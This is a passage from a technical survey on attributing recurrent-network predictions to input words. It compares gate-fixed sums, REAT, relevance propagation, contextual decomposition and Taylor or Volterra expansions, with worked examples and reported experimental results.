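Lu and colleagues also tested whether this route was enough on its own by setting all gates, and every candidate except the subject's, to their average values. The model then chose the right verb form in 70% and 69% of cases for the two longer sentence types, compared with 87% and 96% for the intact model. When they removed the subject's route and kept the rest, accuracy was 51% and 55%, close to guessing. So the route matters, but much of the model's accuracy depends on things that vary from sentence to sentence. It is unclear how much of that is due to the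 gates, because the experiment also fixed the candidates of the other words.

### Does the recurrence inside the candidate matter?

The nested tanh functions would be a minor nuisance if LSTMs made little use of them. Levy, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Long Short-Term Memory as a Dynamically Computed Element-wise Weighted Sum*, derived the gate-fixed sum and argued that it does most of the work. They trained LSTMs with various parts removed on four language tasks, and kept the settings that earlier researchers had tuned for the full LSTM:

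| Version | Language modelling (perplexity, lower is better) | Question answering (F1) | Parsing (labelled attachment) | Translation (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full LSTM | 78.8 | 78.2 | 88.05 | 38.19 |
| Candidate is a linear function of the current word | 76.0 | 77.2 | 88.49 | 37.84 |
| The same, without the output gate | 78.5 | 77.9 | 88.31 | 38.36 |
| Candidate and gates all use only the current word | 82.9 | 77.2 | 87.96 | 36.98 |
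| No gates (a simple recurrent network) | 126.1 | 66.5 | 84.61 | 26.52 |

The language-modelling column is for the larger of two configurations, and the question-answering column is for one of two systems. Removing the recurrence from the candidate reduced performance little or not at all on every task, while removing the gates severely reduced performance on language modelling and translation.

This is good evidence that an LSTM can learn such tasks without the candidate's recurrence. It is weaker evidence about whether a standard LSTM uses that recurrence, because Levy and colleagues trained each version from scratch, and a network may use a component that it could have learned to do without. None of the four tasks resembles parity, where nonlinear recurrence has its clearest advantage.

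In the second and third versions, the gates still depend on the hidden state. Only the fourth version's gates meet the separability requirement, and that version did noticeably worse on translation and on the larger language-modelling set-up, though not on the smaller one.

### Scoring words with fixed gates

Murdoch and Szlam (2017), in *Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks*, used the gate-fixed sum to score the importance of words in ordinary trained LSTMs. They add the terms of the sum in reading order and give each word the change in tanh(cₜ) that its term causes, multiplied by the final output gate and the classifier's weights. An earlier version of their score left out the forget gates at later time steps and marked many irrelevant words as important.

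To test the scores, they collected phrases that consistently pushed the LSTM towards one class, and built a classifier that looks only for those phrases. On Yelp reviews, which average 160 words, the LSTM classified 95.3% correctly, the phrase matcher 86.5%, and a phrase matcher built from gradients 65.0%. On questions about films, the figures were 80.1%, 74.3% and 57.4%. The phrases capture much of what the LSTMs respond to, but a list of phrases can give the same answers as a network without computing them the same way. A year later Murdoch and two colleagues introduced contextual decomposition, which also divides the nonlinear functions among the words.

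Du, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Attribution of Recurrent Neural Network Predictions via Additive Decomposition*, developed a similar method called REAT. It assumes that each step keeps a fraction αₜ of the old hidden state and adds something new. The word at step t gets the new part, scaled by the fractions that later steps keep:

(hₜ − αₜ ⊙ hₜ₋₁) ⊙ αₜ₊₁ ⊙ … ⊙ α_T,

where T is the last step. In a GRU, αₜ is exactly 1 − uₜ. In an LSTM a tanh stands between the cell and the hidden state, so Du and colleagues ignore it and use αₜ = fₜ ⊙ oₜ / oₜ₋₁. That ratio can exceed 1 when the output gate opens, although the method intends αₜ as a fraction.

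REAT's scores add up to the final output whatever values we choose for αₜ, because the part that each term subtracts cancels against the term before it. A correct total is therefore no evidence that the individual scores are right. They can be far off, as in the two-step network, which is a GRU with its update gate stuck at 1. There αₜ is 0, so REAT assigns the whole 0.943 to the second input and nothing to the first, although the first input alone produces 0.642. This happens because REAT assigns each candidate entirely to the current word, including the part that came from the previous hidden state.

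REAT did better on real sentiment classifiers than this example suggests. Du and colleagues took 142 film-review texts with two parts joined by "but", deleted the part with the higher score, and measured how far the predicted probability fell. The average drop with REAT was 0.311 for a GRU and 0.318 for an LSTM, compared with 0.301 and 0.253 for the best of five alternatives.

They also used REAT to find a mistake. An LSTM classified a sentence calling an actor "talented and terribly charismatic" as negative with near certainty, and REAT gave "terribly" the highest score for that prediction. The word also pushed predictions towards the negative class in other sentences.

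### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation also traces what the candidate received from earlier steps. It starts with the network's output score and passes it backwards as relevance, dividing it at each unit among that unit's inputs. At a weighted sum, each input gets relevance in proportion to its contribution. At a tanh, the relevance passes through unchanged. For a gate multiplied by a signal, *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis* (Arras, Montavon and colleagues, 2017) proposed giving all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate, on the grounds that the gate has already determined how much of the signal got through in the forward pass.

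These rules give each token exactly its share in the linear run with fixed gates and tanh ratios, apart from the effect of a small constant that prevents division by zero. The bias vectors also receive a share. In the two-step network the shares are again 0.408 and 0.535. One backward pass adds up all the routes, however many there are.

Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, tested the rule on networks whose correct explanation is known. They trained 50 LSTMs with a single memory cell to add two numbers in a sequence, and another 50 to subtract them. For subtraction, the relevance of the first number should rise with its value, and the relevance of the second should fall as its value rises. When the rule assigned no relevance to the gate, the correlations between relevance and value were 0.985 for the first number and −0.993 for the second.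 Splitting the relevance equally between gate and signal gave 0.077 and −0.289.

They also ran a word-removal test on film-review sentences of at least ten words. From each sentence the network had classified correctly, they removed up to three words, most relevant first, and measured the loss of accuracy. On a scale where random removal scores 0 and a brute-force search for influential words scores 100, the rule that gives gates no relevance scored 97 and the equal split scored −3. Independent work supports this rule. In *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement*, Poerner, Schütze and Roth (2018) also gave gates no relevance, and this version was among the best methods on their test of grammatical agreement.

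Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019) give a mathematical argument for the rule in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*. They approximate the product σ(g)·tanh(s) around the nearest point where it is zero. A sigmoid never reaches 0, so that point has s = 0, where changing the gate has no effect, and the signal therefore gets all the credit. But this choice of reference point assumes the result, because it compares the actual run with one in which the signal is missing and the gate is unchanged. A comparison with a run in which the gate was closed would credit the gate.

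### Words that act only through a gate

Suppose a change in the text turns a gate g into g′ and the signal it multiplies from s into s′. The product changes by

g′s′ − gs = g(s′ − s) + s(g′ − g) + (g′ − g)(s′ − s).

Fixing the gates keeps only the first term. A word that alters a gate and leaves the signal alone contributes entirely through the second.

Arras and colleagues encountered this case in a simple game. A player moves left or right along a line and has to collect a Moneybag before any Coins count, and the reward arrives only at the end. They trained a simplified LSTM to predict the total reward from the sequence of moves and events. It had no forget or output gate, its candidate depended only on the current input, and its input gate depended only on the hidden state. The gate-fixed sum for this network has one term per step, because the candidates don't depend on earlier states.

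The network learned to store the Moneybag in memory and use it to open the input gate of a coin counter. Giving the gates no relevance left the Moneybag with none. Suppose the counter adds 1 for each Coin once its gate is open. A Moneybag followed by two Coins then gives a total of 2. Fixing the gates assigns 1 to each Coin and 0 to the Moneybag, even though the total would have been 0 without the Moneybag because the gate would have stayed shut.

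When they let relevance flow through the input gate, either in equal halves or in proportion to the two inputs, the Moneybag did receive some. Yet these are the rules that failed on subtraction and word removal:

| Rule for a gate times a signal | Subtraction: correlation with each number (ideal 1 and −1) | Word removal score | Moneybag detected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate gets nothing | 0.985, −0.993 | 97 | No |
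| Equal halves | 0.077, −0.289 | −3 | Yes |
| In proportion to the inputs | 0.031, −0.084 | 15 | Yes |

Arras and colleagues designed the arithmetic test to avoid the difficult case. The original adding task uses a separate marker to tell the network which numbers to add, but they dropped the markers because it is unclear how much relevance a marker should get. A marker carries no quantity of its own and, like the Moneybag, affects the result by controlling what the network stores. Even without markers, the rule's results got worse when the LSTMs had more memory cells. In *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, the researchers suspect that such networks also store the numbers in their gates.

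Most words lie between these extremes. In phrases like "not good", the same researchers found an average relevance towards the negative class of 2.5 for the negation and −1.4 for the positive word. In phrases like "very good", scored for the very positive class, the intensifier got 1.1 and the positive word 4.5. These scores look sensible, but they treat "not" as if it had negative content of its own. They don't show that it reverses the word after it, or that it would have a different effect before "bad".

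One response was to change the network to suit the method. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, needed relevance scores to pass a delayed reward back to the actions that earned it. They fixed the forget gate at 1 so that nothing in memory fades, and required the candidates to be positive so that contributions can't cancel. The simplified LSTM in the Moneybag game follows the same design. These changes make the sum easier to interpret, but the input gate still depends on the memory, which is why the method missed the Moneybag's contribution.

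### Why fixing attention patterns loses less

Fixing a transformer's attention patterns drops the same kind of term as fixing the gates. A token that only changes how much attention another token receives gets no credit, which is why the "Aunt Sally" graph omitted the match on "Aunt". None of these studies compared the two losses, but the equations suggest the loss is smaller for attention.

An attention head multiplies everything it moves from one position by a single number. The matrix U Mʰ E, which links a source token to the output, is therefore the same for every text, and only the number multiplying it varies. Levy and colleagues point out that an LSTM has a separate weight for each coordinate of its memory. A different text can scale the coordinates differently, which changes the direction of a token's contribution as well as its size, so there is no fixed table of source tokens and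 outputs to study.

Fixing the attention pattern is enough to make an attention layer linear. In an LSTM, we have to fix the tanh ratios as well as the gates. Even then, the routes through the recurrent matrix change from one text to the next, because every Gₜ contains gates and ratios recorded from that text.

The dropped term is also easier to recover for attention than for a gate. Before the softmax, an attention score is a sum over pairs of sources, so an analyst can find how much the match on "Aunt" contributed. The gate that the Moneybag opened can't be broken down this way, because its value depends on the memory and so on its own earlier values.

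## Can the nonlinearities of an LSTM be divided among its input words?

Holding the gates fixed gives no credit to a word that acts only through a gate, as the Moneybag did. Contextual decomposition divides the gates among the words as well. Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, developed it for ordinary trained LSTMs, which it leaves unchanged. The analyst picks a phrase, which can be one word or several consecutive words, and splits both of the LSTM's states into a part due to the phrase and a remainder:

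hₜ = βₜ + γₜ, cₜ = βᶜₜ + γᶜₜ.

The β parts contain the contributions of the phrase alone, and the γ parts contain all contributions involving other words, including the joint effects of the phrase and its context. All four parts start at zero, and the method updates them at each token alongside the LSTM's normal computation.

### Dividing a sigmoid or a tanh

With the hidden state split in two, the input to each gate is a sum of four terms. For the forget gate,

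fₜ = σ(Wᶠxₜ + Rᶠβₜ₋₁ + Rᶠγₜ₋₁ + bᶠ).

To divide the output among the four, Murdoch and colleagues use an averaging rule from game theory, the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a payoff among players. Add the terms one at a time, record how much the output changes when each one arrives, and average these changes over all possible orders. For a tanh with two terms, the share of y₁ is

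L(y₁) = ½[tanh(y₁) − tanh(0)] + ½[tanh(y₁ + y₂) − tanh(y₂)].

The first bracket is the change in output when y₁ is added before y₂, and the second is the change when it is added after. In any one order the changes add up to the full output, so their averages over all orders do too. Four terms have only 24 orders, so the calculation takes little computation. Applying the same rule directly to the words of a 20-word sentence would require the network's output for each of about a million subsets of words.

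In the two-step network hₜ = tanh(hₜ₋₁ + xₜ) with both inputs at 1, the second tanh receives 0.762 from the first input and 1 from the second. Each input's share of the output is the average of what it would produce alone and what it adds when the other is present. The first input's share is ½(0.642 + 0.181) = 0.412 and the second's is ½(0.762 + 0.301) = 0.531, which add up to exactly the network's output, 0.943. Each share therefore equals what the input would produce alone plus half of the interaction term, −0.461.

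### Dividing a product

Once the gates and the candidate are sums, the products in the cell-state equation can be multiplied out. A term such as (phrase's share of the forget gate) ⊙ (phrase's share of the old cell state) clearly belongs to the phrase. A term that multiplies a share from the phrase by a share from another word could be assigned to either the phrase or the remainder. Murdoch and colleagues assign the phrase only the terms that multiply two shares from the phrase, or a share from the phrase and one from a bias vector, and assign all other terms to the remainder.

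To get the hidden state, the method also divides tanh(cₜ) between βᶜₜ and γᶜₜ. It then multiplies both shares by the undivided output gate, because Murdoch and colleagues found that dividing this gate too did not improve the results, so it still holds one of the three gates fixed. Applying the classifier's weights to β at the last token gives the phrase's score.

The Moneybag game shows the effect of the rule for products. Suppose an input gate has a bias of −4 and a stored Moneybag adds 8 to its input, which opens the gate from σ(−4) = 0.018 to σ(4) = 0.982. The gate multiplies a signal of 1 from the current Coin. If the bias always comes first in the ordering, its share of the gate is 0.018 and the Moneybag's is 0.964. The Coin on its own scores 0.018, the Moneybag on its own scores 0, and a phrase containing both scores 0.982. Holding the gate fixed would have given the Coin all 0.982,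 whereas contextual decomposition attributes 0.964 of it to the two events together.

Murdoch and colleagues use the same subtraction, a phrase's score minus the scores of its parts, to measure interactions in text. The subtraction misses some interactions. In the two-step network, the averaging has already divided the interaction between the two inputs, so the subtraction gives 0.943 − 0.412 − 0.531 = 0, although the true interaction term is −0.461.

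### Why the exact sum is not a path expansion

Path expansion needs linear maps that stay the same while the content passing through them changes, but the functions L are not linear. With the first input fixed, its share of the output in the two-step network is 0.412 when the second input is 1, 0.642 when it is 0 and 0.585 when it is −1. Murdoch and colleagues call the step "linearizing", but Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, avoid the word for this reason.

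There is no single table of source tokens and outputs, just as there is none when the gates are held fixed. Each phrase needs its own pass through the network, and a 20-word sentence has 210 phrases. The score of a phrase also generally differs from the sum of its words' scores, so the scores can't serve as the terms of one expansion.

The step-by-step shares also differ from the Shapley values of the whole network. When the two-step network has a third input of 1, the first input's Shapley value for the final output is 0.238, but dividing one tanh at a time gives it a share of 0.209.

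Many different rules produce parts that add up to the exact total, so exactness can't be used to choose between them. Singh, Murdoch and Yu (2018), in *Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions*, extended the method to image classifiers and found that the original rules worked poorly on deep ones. For a ReLU, they instead give the phrase the function's output on the phrase's part alone, and put the rest in the remainder. Applied to the tanh of the two-step network, this rule also adds up exactly, but it gives the first input 0.642 and the second 0.762, and the subtraction now recovers the full interaction of −0.461.

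### Tests on sentiment classifiers

Murdoch and colleagues trained LSTMs to classify film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (87.2% accuracy) and Yelp reviews (95.4%). They first compared word scores with the coefficients of a logistic regression, a linear model whose coefficients show how positive or negative each word usually is. For phrases, they looked for film reviews containing a phrase of the opposite sentiment that made up between one and two thirds of the text. They then measured how well each method's scores separated the positive phrases from the negative ones, on a scale from 0 to 1:

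| Method | Word correlation, film reviews | Word correlation, Yelp | Separation of opposing phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual decomposition | 0.758 | 0.520 | 0.74 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.724 | 0.471 | 0.33 |
| Removing one word or phrase | 0.510 | 0.358 | 0.58 |
| Gate-fixed sum (Murdoch and Szlam) | 0.490 | 0.560 | 0 |
| Gradient | 0.375 | 0.336 | 0.61 |

The gate-fixed sum did best on the Yelp words, but it scored negative phrases as more positive than positive phrases. Integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a neutral input to the real one, marked 87% of the positive phrases as negative. In "used to be my favorite", contextual decomposition was the only method to score "favorite" as positive and "used to be" as negative.

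Murdoch and colleagues also measured interactions in phrases with a negation. Their scores clearly separated negations that make a phrase positive, as in "isn't a bad film", from those that make it negative, as in "isn't very interesting". With interaction scores computed by removing words, the two groups overlapped around zero.

These tests show that the scores match what readers think the phrases mean. Because the classifier is right 87% of the time, this is reasonable evidence for the method, but a method could pass by tracking ordinary word meanings without describing the LSTM's computation. Three of the four competing methods did not score phrases directly, so their phrase scores were sums of word scores. Jumelet and colleagues point out that the comparison left out relevance propagation.

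A reader can't inspect every phrase, so Singh and colleagues built a search that uses the phrase scores to select phrases and arrange them in a tree. Their method, agglomerative contextual decomposition, starts with single words and repeatedly adds neighbouring words to groups, favouring the additions that most change a group's score. In one film review that the LSTM misclassified, the tree correctly scored a phrase praising the cast as positive and a phrase criticizing the film as negative. The error appeared only where the two phrases joined.

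The 2021 overview *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks* describes a test of whether such trees help people. For each question, 11 people saw explanations of two models, one with randomized weights, and had to pick the more accurate one. For a photograph classifier, only the trees helped people guess better than chance. *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022) contrasts the method that builds these trees with the later HEDGE, which searches in the opposite direction, starting with the whole text and dividing it. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021) notes that this top-down procedure works for any architecture without new derivations.

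### Which interactions belong to the phrase?

Jumelet and colleagues varied how terms are assigned. At each step, the forget gate has three shares (phrase, other words, bias) and the old cell state has two, which gives six products. The input gate and the candidate have three shares each, which gives nine more. The original rule assigns 5 of these 15 terms to the phrase.

They argue that this discards too much. When a language model has to choose between "greet" and "greets", the right form depends only on the subject, but the words in between determine, through the gates, when that information should emerge. The generalised method therefore also assigns to the phrase any term in which the phrase supplies the signal and other words supply the gate. While the network is reading the phrase, the method also adds the product of the two biases, which makes 8 terms. Terms in which a gate from the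 phrase acts on a signal from elsewhere stay in the remainder. In the Moneybag example, the Coin gets 0.982 again and the Moneybag still gets 0.

The researchers applied the method to a two-layer LSTM language model with 650 units per layer, which Gulordava and colleagues had trained on Wikipedia. They computed how often a given part of the model's score favoured the correct verb form:

| Subject and intervening noun | Whole model | Part due to the subject | Part due to the biases | Subject's part without biases |
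|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular, none | 100% | 73.3% | 97.3% | 69.7% |
| Plural, none | 100% | 100% | 32.7% | 100% |
| Singular, plural | 87.2% | 90.3% | 98.8% | 60.5% |
| Plural, singular | 92.0% | 100% | 0.0% | 100% |

The part attributed to the biases includes the network's initial state, and the words still control the gates that scale it. This part strongly favours singular verbs whatever the subject, while a plural subject on its own is enough to produce a plural verb. Jumelet and colleagues conclude that the model predicts a singular verb by default and needs evidence to predict a plural one. Frequency alone doesn't explain this default, since the plural verbs in the test were over five times as common in the training text as the singular ones.

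They found a similar default for pronouns. In sentences such as "The father likes the woman, because he/she", the biases' contribution favoured "he" whatever the genders of the two people. The full model chose "he" in 1.2% of sentences about two women, but in 84.6% of sentences about two people with stereotypically female jobs. Here the default was also the more common word, with "he" nearly four times as frequent as "she".

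How much credit the biases get depends on the ordering rule. Murdoch and colleagues had improved their results by always putting the bias first. Jumelet and colleagues did the same until after peer review, when they noticed the effect and switched to averaging over all orders. For singular subjects with no intervening noun, the subject's contribution without biases favoured the right verb in 7.7% of cases under the old rule and 69.7% under the new one. The asymmetry between singular and plural remained after the change, which makes the default more credible. But the individual percentages depend heavily on the choice of rule, which the network does not determine.

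Jumelet and colleagues describe the link between plural subjects and plural verbs as causal, but their accuracies come from the separated scores. Running the network with part of its state removed would test the causal claim more directly, because the later gates and tanh functions would respond to the change.

### Interactions as a measure of structure

Saphra and Lopez (2020), in *LSTMs Compose—and Learn—Bottom-Up*, turned the leftover interactions into a measurement. For two groups of words A and B, they compute

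DI(A, B) = ‖β(A and B) − β(A) − β(B)‖ / ‖β(A and B)‖,

where β(A) is the part of the hidden state due to A, and the vertical bars denote the length of a vector. They call this decompositional interdependence. A value of 0 means that the two contributions simply add up.

They trained a one-layer LSTM with 400 units on Wikipedia text and measured the interdependence of word pairs in English sentences whose grammatical structure linguists had annotated. Interdependence fell as the words got further apart. Among pairs at the same distance, it was broadly higher for words with closer grammatical links, and this pattern was clearer at longer distances. The LSTM never saw the annotations, so this suggests that it combines words roughly along grammatical lines.

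A second experiment examined how such structure arises in training. Saphra and Lopez generated a million random tokens and inserted 1,000 instances of a rule in which an opening symbol predicts a closing symbol several tokens later, much as "either" predicts "or". In one version, the filler phrases between the symbols also appeared often elsewhere, so the LSTM could memorize them. In the other, they appeared only between the symbols.

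The network trained with familiar fillers learned to predict the closing symbol sooner than the one trained with unfamiliar fillers, but it never learned to predict it with new fillers. The opening symbol's own part of the state did predict the closing symbol, and began to earlier than in the network trained with unfamiliar fillers. Interdependence between the opening symbol and the filler was also much higher in the familiar case and grew during training. Saphra and Lopez conclude that LSTMs build long connections on top of short phrases they have already learned.

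The network's failure on new fillers can be observed without contextual decomposition, but the claim that it had nevertheless learned the rule rests on β alone, which comes from that decomposition. Saphra and Lopez report that β and γ add up to the true output with an error below 0.001%, but they say this figure leaves out the error that matters most for their measure, in how credit is divided between the phrase and its interactions. *Word Interdependence Exposes How LSTMs Compose Representations* (2020), an earlier version of the work, cites evidence that LSTMs are roughly linear on natural text, in which case there would be little interaction to divide. The measure can also miss interactions altogether, as the subtraction did in the two-step network.

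### Adding attention

Kersten, Jumelet and colleagues (2021), in *Attention vs non-attention for a Shapley-based explanation method*, compared a plain LSTM with the SHA-RNN, which combines LSTM layers with a single attention head. They trained both models in English and in Dutch. They then tested whether the subject contributes more to the correct verb form than to the wrong one, as one would expect of a model that gets agreement right.

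With singular subjects, the English models passed in about 90% to 100% of sentences. With plural subjects, the LSTM passed in 12.5% to 90.5% of sentences, depending on the sentence type, and the SHA-RNN in only 2.3% to 15.7%. Yet the SHA-RNN itself chose the correct plural verb in 66% to 99% of the same sentences. The Dutch SHA-RNN did better than the English one, at 20.7% to 66.2%, but still mostly did worse than the Dutch LSTM.

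The pattern resembles the singular default that Jumelet and colleagues found. Kersten and colleagues doubt this explanation because their models predicted plural verbs well, but they do not settle on a cause. The rules they added for the new operations may be partly responsible. Their rule for layer normalization credits the phrase with the normalized version of β alone. Normalization rescales any vector to a standard size, so a phrase that supplies 1% of the signal gets as large a share as one that supplies nearly all of it, provided their β vectors point in the same direction. The softmax rule has a similar flaw, because softmax(β) always sums to 1, however little the phrase contributed. Path expansion in transformers avoids both problems by holding the normalization scale and the attention pattern fixed.

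### Does a phrase have a score of its own?

Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, object that β is supposed to come "solely" from the phrase but still depends on the words around it. The remainder γ appears in the formula for the phrase's share of every sigmoid and tanh, which is why the first input's share in the two-step network varied between 0.412 and 0.642. They argue that this undermines the interaction scores. To measure what two phrases gain by combining, we need to know what each contributes independently of the other. The revised rules of Singh and colleagues don't solve this, because they divide each bias between β and γ in proportion to the size of the two parts.

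They remedy this by averaging over contexts. A language model generates replacements for the neighbouring words, and the phrase's score is the average effect of removing it across these variants. They used 20 samples of 10 neighbouring words. One version, SCD, averages inside the network at each nonlinear function. The other, SOC, only compares the network's outputs with and without the phrase. If the second input of the two-step network is equally likely to be 1, 0 or −1, SCD gives the first input (0.181 + 0.642 + 0.528) / 3 = 0.450, whatever the second input actually was.

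Jin and colleagues tested the methods on film reviews, with an LSTM and with the transformer BERT. They compared word scores with the coefficients of a linear model and phrase scores with human ratings:

| Method | LSTM, words | LSTM, phrases | BERT, phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual decomposition | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Agglomerative version | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| Phrase fed to the network alone | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
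| SCD | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| SOC | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.66 |

Both new methods beat contextual decomposition, by a wide margin on BERT. For the LSTM, however, feeding the network the phrase without its sentence achieves most of the gain with no decomposition. The word correlation of 0.62 is lower than the 0.758 that Murdoch and colleagues reported for film reviews, so results vary between trained networks or implementations.

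A defender of contextual decomposition can reply that the method is meant to explain one prediction, and that a phrase has different effects in different sentences. A single score for "not" across all contexts would explain something else. Jin and colleagues accept part of this, describing their own scores as a global explanation, which captures a model's average behaviour. But they argue that arranging such scores in a tree still explains individual predictions well. Their scores also depend on the language model that supplies the contexts. For example, if the second input in the two-step network were always 1, the first input would score 0.181 instead of 0.450.

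SOC matched the human ratings as well as SCD did on the LSTM and better on BERT. But SOC measures only how the network's output changes when its input changes, so it can't explain how the recurrence works, such as which gate or state carried a phrase's effect.

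## What do Taylor and Volterra series recover?

Contextual decomposition divides the output of each nonlinear function among the words, in proportions that depend on the text. A Taylor series instead replaces the function with a sum of simpler terms whose coefficients come from the network's weights. An analyst can study these coefficients once for all texts, but the sum only approximates the function. A recurrent network can be expanded in its hidden state alone, or in its inputs as well.

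### Expanding around an empty memory

Close to any chosen point, a smooth function is nearly a straight line. Sun and Lu (2022), in *Implicit N-grams Induced by Recurrence*, apply this to the function F that takes a recurrent network from one hidden state to the next. They expand around a hidden state of zero, which is the state of a network that has read nothing yet, and keep only the first-order part:

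hₜ ≈ g(xₜ) + A(xₜ) hₜ₋₁.

The vector g(xₜ) = F(0, xₜ) is the state the network would reach if it read the token with an empty memory. The matrix A(xₜ) is the Jacobian at that point, which holds the partial derivatives of the new state with respect to the old one. Substituting the equation into itself gives

hₜ ≈ Σᵢ A(xₜ) A(xₜ₋₁) … A(xᵢ₊₁) g(xᵢ).

The term for token i depends only on the tokens from i to t, so the hidden state is approximately a sum with one term for every n-gram (a run of n consecutive tokens) that ends at the current token. After "the film was good", the four terms correspond to "good", "was good", "film was good" and the whole phrase.

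Holding the gates and tanh ratios fixed also gave one matrix product for each earlier token, but those matrices contained numbers recorded from one text. In this expansion, the matrix for "good" is the same in every text, and we can compute it from the weights without running the network. The expansion therefore meets the separability requirement, which the frozen LSTM did not.

For the simplest recurrent network, hₜ = tanh(Wxₜ + Rhₜ₋₁), named after Elman, the two functions are

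g(x) = tanh(Wx), A(x) = diag(tanh′(Wx)) R.

The slope of tanh, tanh′, is 1 at zero and close to 0 for large inputs, so the current token determines how strongly each coordinate responds to the old state.

For the GRU, write ū = σ(Wᵘx), r̄ = σ(Wʳx) and z̄ = tanh(Wᶻx) for the update gate, reset gate and candidate that the token would produce on its own, leaving out the bias vectors as Sun and Lu do. Then

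g(x) = ū ⊙ z̄

A(x) = diag(1 − ū) + diag(ū ⊙ tanh′(Wᶻx)) Rᶻ diag(r̄) + diag(z̄ ⊙ σ′(Wᵘx)) Rᵘ.

Sun and Lu use a variant in which the reset gate acts after Rᶻ, so r̄ moves to the other side of that matrix. The first part of A keeps old content in place, and the second sends it through the candidate. The third captures how old content changes the update gate, and so how much of the new candidate the network writes. Freezing the gates removes this third effect.

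In the Moneybag example, the Moneybag and the Coin jointly produced 0.964 of the output, because the Moneybag opened the Coin's gate. The expansion's first-order term for "Moneybag, Coin" is 8 × 0.0177 = 0.141, where 8 is what the Moneybag adds to the gate's input and 0.0177 is the slope of the sigmoid at the gate's bias of −4. The expansion assigns the effect to the right pair of tokens but gives it about a seventh of its true size, because a straight line can't follow the sigmoid as the gate goes from nearly shut to nearly open.

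For the LSTM, Sun and Lu stack the cell state and the hidden state into one vector. A(x) then has four blocks that link the old states to the new ones. With 300 units, each word has a 600 by 600 matrix, which has 360,000 entries.

### How close is the approximation?

In the two-step network hₜ = tanh(hₜ₋₁ + xₜ), g(x) is tanh(x) and A(x) is 1 − tanh²(x). With both inputs at 1, g is 0.762 and A is 0.420, so

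h₂ ≈ 0.762 + 0.420 × 0.762 = 1.081.

The true value is 0.943. The expansion overshoots because it estimates the effect of the stored 0.762 from the slope at an empty memory, while the real curve flattens as the memory fills. The error is 15% at the second step and 27% at the third, and it settles at 37% if the network keeps receiving 1s. When both inputs are 0.1, the error at the second step is under 1%.

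Sun and Lu ran a similar check on networks trained to classify film reviews. At each word of the test set, they gave the expansion the true previous hidden state and compared its prediction with the true next state. The average error, relative to the length of the true vector, was 26.2% for the Elman network, 21.7% for the GRU and 46.6% for the LSTM. Making weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, 30 times as strong lowered the errors to 17.1%, 15.1% and 33.3%.

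These errors are for a single step, and Sun and Lu note that they can accumulate over a sentence, particularly in the LSTM. They conclude that the first-order approximation cannot fully replace the network. They also constrained the recurrent matrices during training, which probably makes these networks easier to approximate than ordinary ones. The LSTM may do worst because nothing keeps its cell state near zero, where the expansion is accurate.

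### Models built from the expansion

The paper's language-modelling results look much better. Sun and Lu took the formulas for A and g as the definition of a new model and compared it with standard networks on three collections of text. In a second version, they kept only the longest n-gram, the one that starts at the first word. The table gives test perplexities:

| Model | Penn Treebank | WikiText-2 | WikiText-103 |
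|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 110.1 | 136.8 | 113.3 |
| GRU expansion, all n-grams | 111.1 | 140.2 | 115.2 |
| GRU expansion, longest n-gram only | 138.8 | 160.0 | Did not converge |
| LSTM | 109.8 | 140.4 | 112.4 |
| LSTM expansion, all n-grams | 113.2 | 142.5 | 112.6 |
| LSTM expansion, longest n-gram only | 117.0 | 145.7 | Did not converge |

The models that use all n-grams come within about 3% of the standard ones. They match or beat the standard models on film-review sentiment (89.6% against 87.2% for the GRU on long reviews) but do a little worse at classifying the relation between two entities in a sentence (an F1 score of 59.7 against 62.2).

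These scores show that a recurrence that is linear in its state can learn these tasks nearly as well as a GRU. They don't measure how closely an already trained GRU matches its own expansion, because Sun and Lu trained all of these models from scratch and the weights adapted to the simplified recurrence. The evidence on that is the errors of 15% to 47% per step. The retraining experiments of Levy and colleagues have the same limitation as these scores.

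The negation test does use the weights of trained standard networks. Sun and Lu extracted 73 positive adjectives, such as "enjoyable", and 47 negative ones, such as "tedious", from the vocabulary of the film reviews. They computed the n-gram term for each adjective alone and for the adjective preceded by "not", and turned each term into a score with the classifier's output weights. In the GRU and the LSTM, adding "not" generally reversed the sign of the score for both kinds of adjective. Models built from the simpler Elman formulas failed on the negative adjectives.

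The term for "not good" is A(good) g(not). The vector g(not) is the same before every adjective, and the adjective's matrix determines whether "not" counts for or against the film. Relevance propagation gave "not" a negative score in "not good", but that score did not indicate what "not" would do before "bad". Here we can compute both cases from the weights. This result covers only the sign of one term, and Sun and Lu did not remove the term from a running network to see whether its prediction changed.

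Degrees of sentiment were harder, and in a five-level version of the task, their first models handled "very" much worse than "not". They attribute this to "very" being rarer in the training data (1,729 occurrences against 4,601). After they trained their simplified models on the average over all positions instead of the last position, "very" generally strengthened an adjective and "not" weakened it.

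### Expanding in the inputs as well

The n-gram expansion is linear in the old state, but it leaves the current token inside a tanh. A Volterra series expands that too. It writes the output of a system with memory as a sum over single past inputs, then over products of two past inputs, then of three, and so on:

y(t) = k₀ + Σ k₁(p) x(t−p) + Σ k₂(p, q) x(t−p) x(t−q) + …

The numbers p and q count steps into the past. The coefficients k₁, k₂ and so on are the Volterra kernels. Vito Volterra introduced such expansions in the early 1900s, and engineers have long used them to describe circuits and other systems whose internals they don't know.

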